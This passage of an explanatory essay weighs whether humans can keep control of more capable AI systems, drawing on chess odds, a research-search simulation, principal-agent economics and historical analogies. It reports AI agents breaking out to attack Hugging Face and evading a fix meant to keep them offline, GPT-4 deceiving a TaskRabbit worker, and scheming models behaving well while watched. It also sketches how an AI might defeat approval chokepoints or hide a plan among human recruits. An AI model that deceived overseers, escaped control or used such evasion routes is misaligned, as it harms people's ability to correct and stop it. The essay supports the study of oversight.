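Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies assumes that computing becomes far cheaper. At 2021 prices, training with 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output that year. If developers need less computation for training, the same calculation gives fewer copies. The figure is also about ten thousand times the number of agents Anthropic was running in August 2026.

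His argument depends even more on the copies acting together, which he assumes without trying to prove. Copies of one model share their training, so they might well reach the same conclusions without much discussion. But agreement isn't guaranteed, since some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can be confident of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how it would win. Someone playing a top chess engine can predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict its next move. Anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as the engine. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed from seeing the first Spanish ships what the soldiers' guns would do.

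They give one illustrative story, in which an AI escapes from its developer's computers, gets money, works through people who mostly don't know whom they are working for, and weakens humanity with an engineered disease. A flaw in this plan would not refute their argument, because they expect a real superintelligence to have a better plan.

That makes their prediction hard to test. People trust a chess engine to win because engines have beaten strong players in thousands of games from equal positions. There is no comparable record for contests over control of the world. People would also be less confident in a chess engine that had to start without its queen, and an AI would start with almost nothing of its own, while people hold the power stations, the armies and the off switches.

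### Why intelligence may not bring power

Richard Ngo has pointed out that a single modern person could not take over the Stone Age world. Such a person would know vastly more than anyone around them, and might know about steel, gunpowder and antibiotics. But they would have no mines, furnaces or trained workers, wouldn't speak the language, and would depend on their neighbours for food.

An AI system would have several advantages over the time traveller. It already speaks the local languages, it can copy itself, and people have already built the factories and networks it would want to use. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, takes the danger seriously and describes two ways it could arise. One AI might seize control through technological breakthroughs, or several misaligned AIs might gradually gain influence until they are more powerful than both humans and aligned AIs. He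 thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, but also on factors other than the AI's intelligence, including how transparent the systems are, how tightly people restrict their use, and how well governments and companies coordinate.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most thorough case that capability is not the same as power. The two computer scientists expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, and they think people owe their power mainly to tools and institutions. People today are probably not much cleverer than their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, but they can do far more. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between inventing a method, building products and getting them adopted, and they expect adoption to lag decades behind where mistakes are dangerous. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites self-driving cars,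 which took decades to develop, and electric motors, which factory owners could exploit fully only after reorganising their factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restates the thesis as a long causal chain from more capable AI to its effects on society. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish places the disagreement at one link of this chain, the one between capability and power. People who worry about superintelligence treat a more capable system as more powerful almost by definition, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power it gets.

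The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by a group that forecasts rapid progress, disputes both that adoption will be slow and that control can be sufficient without alignment. Recent experience with software supports the group on adoption, since many programmers have switched off Claude Code's permission checks. Hospitals and power companies may well adopt AI more slowly. But slow adoption limits only the power that people give to AI. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without anyone's permission, and a hostile system would also act without waiting for an institution to adopt it.

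### How much of a head start offsets skill

Chess provides a way to measure how many resources make up for a lack of skill, because the stronger player can start without some of their pieces, which is called playing at odds. The best engines are rated some 700 points above the best human player, which by the Elo formula gives that player an expected score of less than 2 per cent from an equal position. The gap is only approximate, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and people against other people.

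In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six rapid games against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. Smerdon won 5–1. A player normally needs to be about 280 rating points stronger than the opponent to score that well, but Komodo was roughly 900 points stronger than Smerdon. The knight was therefore worth nearly 1,200 points in this match, though this is only a rough estimate from six games.

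The same head start later proved too small. By 2025, developers had trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. One of them played Hikaru Nakamura, among the best fast players in the world, without one of its knights and still won most of their blitz games. Another starts without its queen and beats many club players. Time limits explain part of the difference from Smerdon's match. Blitz gives a player only a few minutes for the whole game, and people use extra material far better when they have time to avoid traps. A player who is ahead also does best to exchange pieces and simplify, but Leela had learned to keep positions complicated, where people make mistakes.

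These matches support both sides of the argument. A side with a big enough lead in resources can beat a far more skilful opponent, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the lead needed can grow within a few years as the more skilful side improves, and nobody knows in advance how large it has to be.

Chess differs from a real conflict in ways that mostly favour the human player:

- Both players see the whole board, while a hostile AI could hide its preparations.
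- Players take turns, so an engine that thinks a million times faster still gets one move for each of its opponent's.
- The pieces are fixed. An engine can't invent a new one, buy an extra knight or persuade its opponent's bishop to change sides.
- The game begins at an agreed moment, but an AI could wait until people had given it more resources.

People have other advantages in the real world. They can change the rules or switch the AI off. Leela also learned to play at odds from an enormous number of practice games, each with a clear result. An AI system couldn't rehearse the overthrow of humanity this way, and a simulation of eight billion people would leave out much of what decides whether a plan works. The AI might have to get an unfamiliar plan right on the first attempt, a difficulty that MIRI usually says faces the people trying to align it.

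### Luuk's simulation of a cleverer searcher

An AI system that lacked resources might try to invent its way to power, for instance with a new weapon or a cheap way to build robots. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, examined how much intelligence would help with that. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Luuk treats invention as a search through hypotheses, of which only a fraction r are productive. An agent with skill β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its overall chance of a productive choice is β + (1 − β)r, so a stronger agent's advantage over a weaker one is

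M = (β₁ + (1 − β₁)r) / (β₂ + (1 − β₂)r),

where β₁ is the stronger agent's skill and β₂ the weaker one's. Suppose their skills are 0.9 and 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive. The stronger agent then chooses well 91 per cent of the time and the weaker one 19 per cent, so the stronger agent reaches its next useful result 4.8 times as fast. If every hypothesis is productive, the advantage disappears, because guessing works just as well. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the advantage rises towards 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it.

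Luuk then simulated whole research programmes. Each has 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent can test only after confirming others. Most settings also include dead-end hypotheses, up to nine for each real one. An agent finishes when it has made every gain it can. The table shows the average time to finish over 100 runs, measured in units of one digital test.

| Setting | Weaker agent (skill 0.1) | Stronger agent (skill 0.9) | Advantage |
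|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% known at the start, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital research, 10% known at the start | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical research, 10% known at the start | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Research that needs physical tests is far slower for everyone. In Luuk's simulation, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis took 9.4 units of time in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one, about 95 times as long. Most of this slowdown follows from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 units. Skill can't remove it, because agents of every skill level confirmed about 9 to 12 hypotheses on average, and even a perfect searcher has to wait for those tests.

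Luuk concludes that people who predict a very rapid takeover face a dilemma. If the remaining problems are easy, a superintelligence has little advantage. If they are hard, its advantage is large, but mainly because everyone else slows down, so a large advantage doesn't imply fast progress. In the first two settings, adding duds more than quadrupled the weaker agent's time and added about one unit to the stronger agent's.

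How reassuring this is depends on what people do with the time. If one unit were a day, the stronger agent would need about 2.7 years for the physical research and the weaker one would need 24. Those 2.7 years would give people a long time to notice the work and stop it, but they could not make the same discoveries first.

To study chokepoints, Luuk chose ten hypotheses on which many others depend and made an agent wait for authorisation before testing each one. In the digital setting, each wait lasted 20 time units. The stronger agent then took nearly five times as long as it did without the waits, and the weaker one only 1.6 times as long, so the stronger agent's advantage fell from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk infers that chokepoints are especially effective against superintelligent agents, because such agents waste little time on anything else.

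The chokepoints narrowed the stronger agent's lead only in relative terms. They delayed the stronger agent by 41 units and the weaker one by 56, so the lead grew from about 80 units to about 95. Even with chokepoints, the stronger agent finished well before the weaker one did without them. Chokepoints are useful to people because the delay gives them time to find out what the AI is doing.

### Would the chokepoints hold?

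In the simulation, every authorisation arrives after a fixed wait. The chokepoints are stronger than real ones because the agent can't forge, steal or bypass an authorisation, but weaker because the simulated authority never refuses a request. A real authority that refused a request for dangerous materials could end the project, at least by that route.

Luuk discusses the objection that every complex system has some flaw which a superintelligence would find. He accepts that if this is true, no control of this kind will work and everything depends on alignment. But he replies that superintelligence alone isn't enough to defeat control. The AI must also find the flaw, have the access to exploit it, and do so before anyone reacts, all of which depend on how people have built the particular system. Events in 2026 give some support to both views. OpenAI's agents got around the repair that was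 meant to keep them offline, but they never took away the company's ability to end the test.

Requiring two people to approve an action is a common chokepoint. If an AI can deceive each of them one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, it gets past both one time in a hundred. Over 100 independent attempts, however, it would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the same forged document convinces both people, the second approval adds no protection. Luuk therefore recommends confirmation through separate channels, limits on how often a system may try, and physical keys for the most dangerous actions. However well an AI writes software, it would still need to get a person to turn the key.

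### Does skill have a ceiling?

The limit of 9 on the stronger agent's advantage comes from the skills Luuk assigned. The simulation doesn't show that people have a skill of 0.1. If their skill were 0.009, the limit would be 100. The simulated advantage in digital research was 54.5. The formula supports only the weaker conclusion that some limit exists for any given pair of searchers.

Skill in this model can't rise above 1, which means always making the best choice from a list. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 made research only 2 to 12 per cent faster. But human scientists also think of hypotheses that aren't on any list, and they find ways to learn more from each experiment. A superintelligence might do both much better.

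An AI might also make the tests faster. Suppose a project needs ten physical tests of 100 units of time each, or 1,000 in all. If an AI first spends three such tests developing an instrument that cuts each later test to 10 units, it finishes in 400. Luuk replies that somebody has to test the new method too, but concedes that the simulation leaves out the gains that would follow. In biology, DeepMind's AlphaFold already predicts within minutes many protein structures that would once have taken months of laboratory work to determine. It learned to do so from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over half a century, so the faster method still depended on a great many slow experiments.

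The formula also leaves out speed, since both agents take the same time over each test. If an AI chose 4.8 times as well as people and also ran digital tests ten times as fast, its advantage would be 48. Each agent also searches its own copy of the same world, and neither can sabotage the other or call the police. The simulation therefore measures which agent finishes first, and that agent may not win a contest in which they can interfere with each other.

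### Goals that need no laboratory

An AI could avoid the delays of physical research by choosing a plan that doesn't require it. Luuk accepts that this is the weakest part of the argument, because software tests run at computer speed and many can run at once. An AI might empty bank accounts or shut down a cloud service before anyone understood the first alert. It might also use a dangerous machine that already exists, in which case it would only need to get access.

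An AI that won by purely digital means would find it hard to keep its victory. Its servers need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people run the power stations and chip factories. Faster machines also use a lot of energy. An AI that crippled the economy within an hour could lose power within a week, unless it had robots or willing people to maintain its hardware. An AI that could wait would have good reason to do so until people had automated those jobs.

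Waiting is risky for the AI too, because developers keep training new models, and a successor with different goals might replace it or expose it. So the physical economy rules out most scenarios in which an AI takes over overnight, but it doesn't prevent a takeover by an AI that can stay hidden for years.

### Working through people

An AI without a body can pay people to do physical work for it. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's model GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment, and the worker helped. Researchers helped the model with some of the steps. A year later, the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal, knowing it was a chatbot.

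People are harder to recruit for something they would object to. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive side in 64 per cent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. But changing one's mind in an online debate does a person no harm, so the result doesn't contradict the prediction.

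Human recruits also slow an AI to human speed, and any of them may reveal the plan. Suppose an AI has 100 recruits and each has a 1 per cent chance per month of alerting someone. The chance that the plan stays secret for a year is about six in a million. If the recruits think they are doing ordinary work, and each one's monthly chance of alerting someone is only one in 10,000, the chance of secrecy rises to 89 per cent. An AI would therefore do much better to divide its plan into jobs that look innocent than to persuade people to betray their own side. Banks and sellers of dangerous materials can make this harder by checking who the final customer is.

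### AI on the human side

People would also have AI systems of their own. In Luuk's formula, if one hypothesis in ten is productive and AI assistants raise people's skill from 0.1 to 0.8, the advantage of an opponent with a skill of 0.9 falls from 4.8 to 1.1. A comment on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, similarly concludes that a single AI would have to outdo the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial, many of them specialists, to take control of the world.

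Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't help if they share goals that people don't and are willing to work together. In Ngo's scenario, several misaligned AIs gain influence, and none of them needs to defeat the rest. The outcome then depends on whether the AI assistants are really on the human side, and people face the problem of finding AI overseers they can trust.

Honest AI assistants may still be weaker than the system they face, because the models people have had the most time to test will be older ones. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a model six months behind the leading one can handle tasks only about a third as long. People could partly compensate by running more copies, because they control most of the world's computers. This works well for jobs that many agents can share, such as searching software for security flaws.

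An attacker needs only one flaw, however. If a system has 100 flaws and the defenders have a 95 per cent chance of finding each, they will find all of them less than 1 per cent of the time. Defenders do better if an intruder has to get through several separately built layers, and if they begin before the attacker does. People can also use an assistant they don't fully trust to look for flaws, since they can confirm each flaw by reproducing it. They have to examine its repairs more carefully, because a repair could contain a new flaw.

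## Have weaker parties kept control of stronger ones?

People have long relied on helpers stronger or better informed than themselves, and have usually kept control of them. Other species have fared much worse against humans. Both sides in the dispute over AI cite such cases, but they seldom examine why the weaker party kept or lost control.

### Gorillas and domestic animals

The gorilla problem is Stuart Russell's name for the question of whether humans can keep their power and independence among much more intelligent machines. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them, even though gorillas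 are much stronger.

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla comparison depicts helplessness without explaining which abilities would put a machine in the human position. Joe Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but also finds the comparison "far from airtight". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people owe their power mainly to tools and institutions, though AI systems could use existing tools and institutions too.

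People also control animals much stronger than themselves. A horse weighs about seven times as much as its rider, and an Asian elephant about 50 times as much as its keeper. People do this by breeding and training the animals and by controlling their food and enclosures. These cases are reassuring about strong robots but not about machines more intelligent than people, because people are more intelligent than the animals they control.

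### Shaping the minds people build

Carlsmith's main reply to the gorilla problem is that apes did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of the process that produces AI systems. Selective breeding shows how powerful this kind of control can be. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in which he bred only the tamest foxes. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the cubs were eager for human company.

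Carlsmith adds that having some control over the process doesn't guarantee the intended result, and finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) explains why. Evolution selected for animals that left many surviving offspring, and it gave humans a desire for friends and useful skills because these helped them have such offspring. People now pursue friendship and careers even when this means having fewer children. Training might similarly give an AI system a goal that coincides with winning human approval during training but diverges from it afterwards.

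Such a goal can be hard to detect. If every training example has the same shape and is red, a network may learn to recognise the colour when its developers meant it to recognise the shape. Both rules fit the training examples, so the error doesn't show until the network is given the same shape in blue. A system that understands its situation could also behave well on purpose until training ends, whereas Belyaev's foxes couldn't pretend to be tame in order to be allowed to breed.

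The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that in 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. The decision supports the view that humans can keep control, since OpenAI could inspect and discard a mind it had made, which no ape could do with early humans. It also supports the opposite view, because OpenAI's training had produced the wrong result and the company could act only because its tests detected the problem.

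### The child who has to hire an adult

Cotra's story of an eight-year-old who inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it is about this problem of selection. Cotra divides the applicants into three types. Saints want to help the child, sycophants want to please the child or follow instructions to the letter, and schemers want the company for themselves. The child could try three tests:

- ask applicants to explain their plans, although a child can't tell a good plan from one that only sounds good;
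- choose whoever decides as the child would, which selects either someone who will run the company like an eight-year-old or someone who is pretending;
- give each applicant a trial period, in which a schemer will behave perfectly.

All three tests fail because the child sees only behaviour, and every type of applicant has a reason to behave well while the child is watching. Cotra notes that developers also judge models mostly by their behaviour, since they understand little of what happens inside them.

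Real children inherit fortunes and usually keep them. Courts supervise their trustees, accountants examine the books, and a trustee who steals may go to prison. The people who do this checking understand money as well as the trustee does. Cotra deliberately leaves them out of the story because humanity has no one more capable than itself to call on. Cotra reports that optimists would use AI systems to check each other, rewarding some for exposing others. Pessimists doubt this would work, because they expect most systems to be schemers that don't care about the reward and would rather cooperate with one another once they are collectively stronger than humans.

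### What economists say about better-informed agents

Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal, and whoever carries it out an agent. If the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different, the principal gets less than a perfect agent would deliver. Part of what the principal loses may go to the agent as an agency rent, a gain beyond what the agent needed to accept the job.

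Suppose a job is worth £200 to an owner and costs a contractor either £60 or £100, with equal probability, and only the contractor knows which. The owner does best to offer £100, which the contractor always accepts, and gains £100. The contractor would accept an offer of £60 only half the time, so the owner would gain £70 on average. If the owner knew the cost, the average gain would be £120, so not knowing it costs the owner £20 on average, which the contractor receives as rent.

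If the contractor becomes more capable and the job costs £30 or £50, the owner offers £50, of which £10 is rent on average, and gains £150. If the possible costs are £10 and £100, the average rent rises to £45, but the owner still gains £100 by hiring. The rent depends on how much the owner can't see, and a more capable contractor may leave the owner better off.

Paul Christiano expects AI systems to pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, until people lose their influence over society. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Robin Hanson questions this using research on principal-agent problems, in which one party relies on another to act for it. He argues that losses to agents probably grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so people who get twice as much done lose about twice as much to imperfect agents and still come out ahead. The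 models in this research usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the agents in them gain only modest rents. Hanson knows of no finding that smarter agents are worse when everything else is equal.

However, everything else may not be equal. Hanson lists hidden information, hidden actions and easy coordination between agents among the things that do make delegation harder. When AI agents produce more than anyone can read, much of what they do goes unseen, even if they don't mean to hide it. As for coordination, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

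Hanson also asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do worse with more capable ones. English history has examples of capable men both protecting and overthrowing a child king. Henry III became king at nine, during a civil war and a French invasion, and his regent, the veteran commander William Marshal, saved the throne for him. Edward V became king at twelve in 1483. His uncle Richard, also an able commander, became his protector, had him declared illegitimate and took the crown within three months. The outcome depended on the protector's loyalty, and his ability increased how much he could help or harm the king.

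### How much the theory settles

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson found that this research settles little about AI either way. Even after asking several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also found that small changes in the models' assumptions change the results a great deal.

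Christiano said that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents. In that scenario, the danger comes later, when AI systems use what they have saved. If an employee spends their wages on a gun and shoots the employer, economists don't count the shooting as an agency rent. Modest rents could also add up. Suppose AI systems gain 2 per cent of humans' remaining wealth each year and never give any back. After 34 years, humans would own about half of all wealth. If total wealth grew by 3 per cent a year, they would also be 37 per cent richer than when they started, so they might not notice a problem.

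Most of the models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson quote an example from Russell in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It invents a catalyst that succeeds but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and people slowly suffocate. An owner who never thought of this action can't forbid it. Models that leave out such surprises can't show that they won't happen. One commenter answered that ordinary employers face surprises too, so economists would have added surprises to the models if doing so explained much. Economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted thought models with surprises would teach little, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions.

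Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, observe that a contract can't specify what to do in every situation. Employers cope because courts and common decency fill the gaps. A contract to deliver peas may not mention rotten ones, for example, but it is still clear that rotten peas are unacceptable. An AI system may know these conventions but have no reason to respect them.

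Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, makes the objection that matters most for control. He argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it, so Hanson's case depends on institutions or rivals that can punish AI systems. Carlier and Davidson expect people to stop using systems they can't punish, but that would help only if people found out in time and could still stop. Carlier and Davidson also doubt that the prospect of future business would keep a very powerful AI honest, because it could copy itself, force people to work for it or deal with other AI systems instead.

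The theory still has uses despite these doubts. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that it suits AI agents because they have hidden information and sometimes covert goals. The paper also argues that economists had already described forms of deception that AI researchers have only recently named. The theory may be most useful for reducing what agents can hide, but it is much less informative about an agent that no longer needs its principal.

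### Shareholders and managers

Shareholders in a large company usually know far less about it than its managers do. They rely on auditors, an elected board, courts, paying managers in shares, and the threat that a rival will buy a badly run company and replace its managers. These checks fail when the people responsible for them depend on those they are supposed to check. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for the company. Enron's shares fell from about $90 in August 2000 to less than $1 by the end of 2001, as its accounting fraud came to light.

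Shareholders also have protections that don't depend on understanding managers. They can lose no more than they paid for their shares, and someone who owns shares in 100 companies can survive the collapse of one. People can similarly give AI agents limited budgets and spread work among different systems, but humanity as a whole can't diversify against a permanent loss of control.

A corporation is more capable than any one person in some ways, but Carlsmith points out that human abilities still constrain it and human values still guide it. A company run entirely by AI systems would lack both restraints, which further limits this comparison.

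### Governments and armies

Many elected governments have controlled their armies for generations, even though the armies have far more weapons and often know more about fighting. The governments pay the soldiers and buy the ammunition, and the US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Officers live in the same country as the civilians they serve, and usually learn from the start of their careers that obeying elected leaders is part of the job.

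A general who wants to seize power also needs thousands of people to cooperate. In April 1961 four French generals took over Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the rebels, and the revolt collapsed within days. A commander whose weapons were run by obedient AI systems wouldn't need those conscripts. Soldiers' refusal also wouldn't protect a government from an AI system that commanded the weapons itself.

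But armies have often taken power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Carlier and Davidson suggest that armed protectors are a closer parallel to many AI risk scenarios than ordinary employees are, since bodyguards have killed the leaders they were meant to protect. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, when she was prime minister of India. Civilian control of armies shows that weaker parties can govern stronger ones for a long time, but it depends on conditions that many countries have failed to maintain.

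### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. At a conference in August 2025, he used this example to argue that developers should give AI systems something like a maternal instinct (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Like those who argue from instrumental convergence, he expects capable agents to try to stay alive and gain control, and he thinks that trying to dominate them won't work.

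According to Fortune (2025), Hinton thinks the assumption that people can control AI will no longer hold once it is superintelligent, and that AI systems "will be the mothers, and we will be the babies". His comparison is therefore not an argument that humans can stay in charge.

A baby has only narrow control over its mother. It can get milk or attention by crying, but it has almost no ability to direct, limit, correct or stop her. It can't change her plans, refuse a vaccination or replace her with somebody better. The baby does well because its mother cares about it, and because relatives and the law may step in if she doesn't. Most babies also outgrow this dependence, whereas humans might depend on AI permanently.

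A stronger party's goodwill can help a weaker one. Mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s because people have protected them, but the gorillas have no say in how long that protection will continue.

Hinton isn't confident that developers can create such care. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that in October he questioned whether a protective instinct would last in a system that could rewrite its own code.

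A month earlier, Hinton had said that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In his example, a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would realise that nobody meant that. But understanding what people meant doesn't ensure that a system will pursue it.

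### A machine with a reason to accept correction

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell proposes making capable machines accept correction by building them to want only what people want but to be unsure what that is. Such a machine has a reason to keep its off-switch working, because a person who reaches for the switch probably knows that something is wrong.

Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70 per cent chance of bringing its owner a benefit of 10 and a 30 per cent chance of doing harm of 20. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 on average. If the owner can tell whether the plan is harmful and will stop it if it is, letting the owner decide is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7. If the owner judges wrongly with probability e, letting the owner decide is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, which is more than 1 as long as the owner is wrong less than 46 per cent of the time.

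The robot has less reason to defer once it knows more. If it is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 8.5, and letting the owner decide is worth more only if the owner is wrong less than about 10 per cent of the time. The further the machine's judgement exceeds its owner's, the weaker the case for obedience can become, even when their goals match exactly. To build such a machine, developers would also have to overcome the difficulty of shaping its goals.

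### Would an AI trust a stronger successor?

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that an AI trying to become more powerful would face the same problem as its makers. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips, in a world where the strong can take everything from the weak. To gain power, it has to switch on another AI that specialises in gaining power. It would lose control of that specialist if three things were true:

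- the specialist has different interests;
- it wants more resources than it can get without taking the paperclip maker's;
- it is stronger than the paperclip maker.

The specialist would then take the paperclip maker's resources along with everyone else's, and there would be no more paperclips. A paperclip maker intelligent enough to foresee this would leave the specialist switched off. It could still use research AIs that can't seize anything, but it would have to trade for its materials.

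Gans names two ways the argument could fail. An AI might be better than people at giving a successor the right goals, although Gans sees no clear reason to expect this. It might also improve itself without creating a separate successor, keeping its original goals as it learns. Gans leaves that possibility open and says the paper is not a call for complacency.

Another way around the problem could be for an AI to run more copies of itself, which it might trust more than a newly designed specialist. Gans's model also starts with only one AI. An AI that feared a rival might risk building a stronger successor, since it would lose its resources anyway if the rival built one first. The argument gives some AI systems a reason for caution, but people can't rely on it to limit a system that is already stronger than they are.

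### Which conditions hold between people and AI?

Five conditions recur in these cases. The table gives a rough judgement of each, including for the AI systems of late 2026.

| Weaker and stronger party | Shared interests | Stronger depends on weaker | Rivals check the stronger | Enforceable rules | Relative power changes slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and humans | Few | No | No | Only rules humans make | Yes |
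| Baby and mother | Strong | No | Relatives may | Yes | Yes |
| Shareholders and managers | Partial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Government and army | Usually | Yes | Often | Mostly | Usually |
| Humans and AI | Uncertain | Yes, for now | Partly | Mostly | No |

No single condition is enough. Human power over gorillas grew very slowly, but gorillas couldn't use the time to prepare. A baby doesn't need its mother to depend on it, because she cares about it so strongly. Shareholders can work with selfish managers because the other conditions are met.

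AI systems' dependence on people is probably the strongest protection people have now, although it shrinks as machines take over the jobs that keep those systems running. People can also depend on AI systems. A hospital that can't treat patients without an AI system will hesitate to switch it off, just as a government that can't defend its borders without a particular army will hesitate to dismiss its generals.

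Rivalry among AI systems helps humans keep control only if the systems don't collude. Different developers, separate training and rewards for exposing faults make collusion less likely, but Enron's auditor was a separate firm and still failed to expose its fraud. Rules are more dependable when someone outside the AI system enforces them, as a bank does when it refuses a payment. They would be less dependable if AI systems also ran the banks, the police and the courts.

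AI differs from the cases in which weaker parties have done well because it is changing faster. Civilian control of armies and the laws protecting shareholders developed over centuries, often in response to failures. The United States responded quickly when Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, but it still took nearly eight months to pass stricter rules for auditors and executives. By then, companies still worked much as they had before the bankruptcy. If AI agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a law passed eight months after an AI failure will apply to agents that can handle tasks almost five times as long as the agents that caused it could.

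## Will people keep humans in charge when doing so slows them down?

Even if AI systems never resist their owners, the owners may stop supervising them to save time. As machines get faster, waiting for a person takes up a larger share of the time spent on each job, so a company gains more by leaving the person out.

### What a five-minute approval costs

Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to prepare a contract and a manager needs 5 minutes to approve it. If an AI system prepares it s times faster and the manager still needs 5 minutes, the whole job takes 60/s + 5 minutes.

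| Preparation | Total time | Share spent on approval | Overall speed-up | Gain from skipping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the employee | 65 minutes | 8% | 1 | 1.1 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 11 minutes | 45% | 5.9 | 1.8 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 5.6 minutes | 89% | 11.6 | 9.3 times faster |
| 1,000 times faster | 5.1 minutes | 99% | 12.8 | 84 times faster |

If the company keeps the approval step, the job can never become more than 13 times faster (65/5), however good the AI system is. When the employee did the work, few managers would have skipped approval and risked a bad contract to save 8 per cent of the time. Once preparation is 100 times faster, a competitor that skips approval finishes nine contracts in the time this company takes to finish one.

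The company's machines can start the next contract while the manager reads the last one, so they don't have to sit idle. But one manager can approve only 12 contracts an hour, so the company has to hire more managers as output grows, and a customer in a hurry still has to wait for approval.

The gains measured so far are smaller than the time agents spend waiting for people would suggest. Removing every such wait would make agents' sessions at Anthropic about five times faster. But automatic approval increased the number of changes the company's business customers finished by only about 25 per cent, perhaps because people still had to decide what to build and check the result.

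### Why companies drop a safeguard they would like everyone to keep

Suppose two competing companies both require human approval of their AI's decisions. If only one drops the requirement, it takes customers from the other. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage, and accidents reduce both companies' profits.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps approval | £10 million | £4 million |
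| Company drops approval | £14 million | £7 million |

Each company earns more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and earn £7 million instead of £10 million, even if both wanted to keep it. Senior employees of several leading AI companies described a similar problem in July 2026, when they signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

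Competition is often less severe than this. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom, and both stay in business. A company that is 1.8 times slower because it requires human approval might survive on its reputation, but one that is nine times slower probably couldn't if its customers care about speed.

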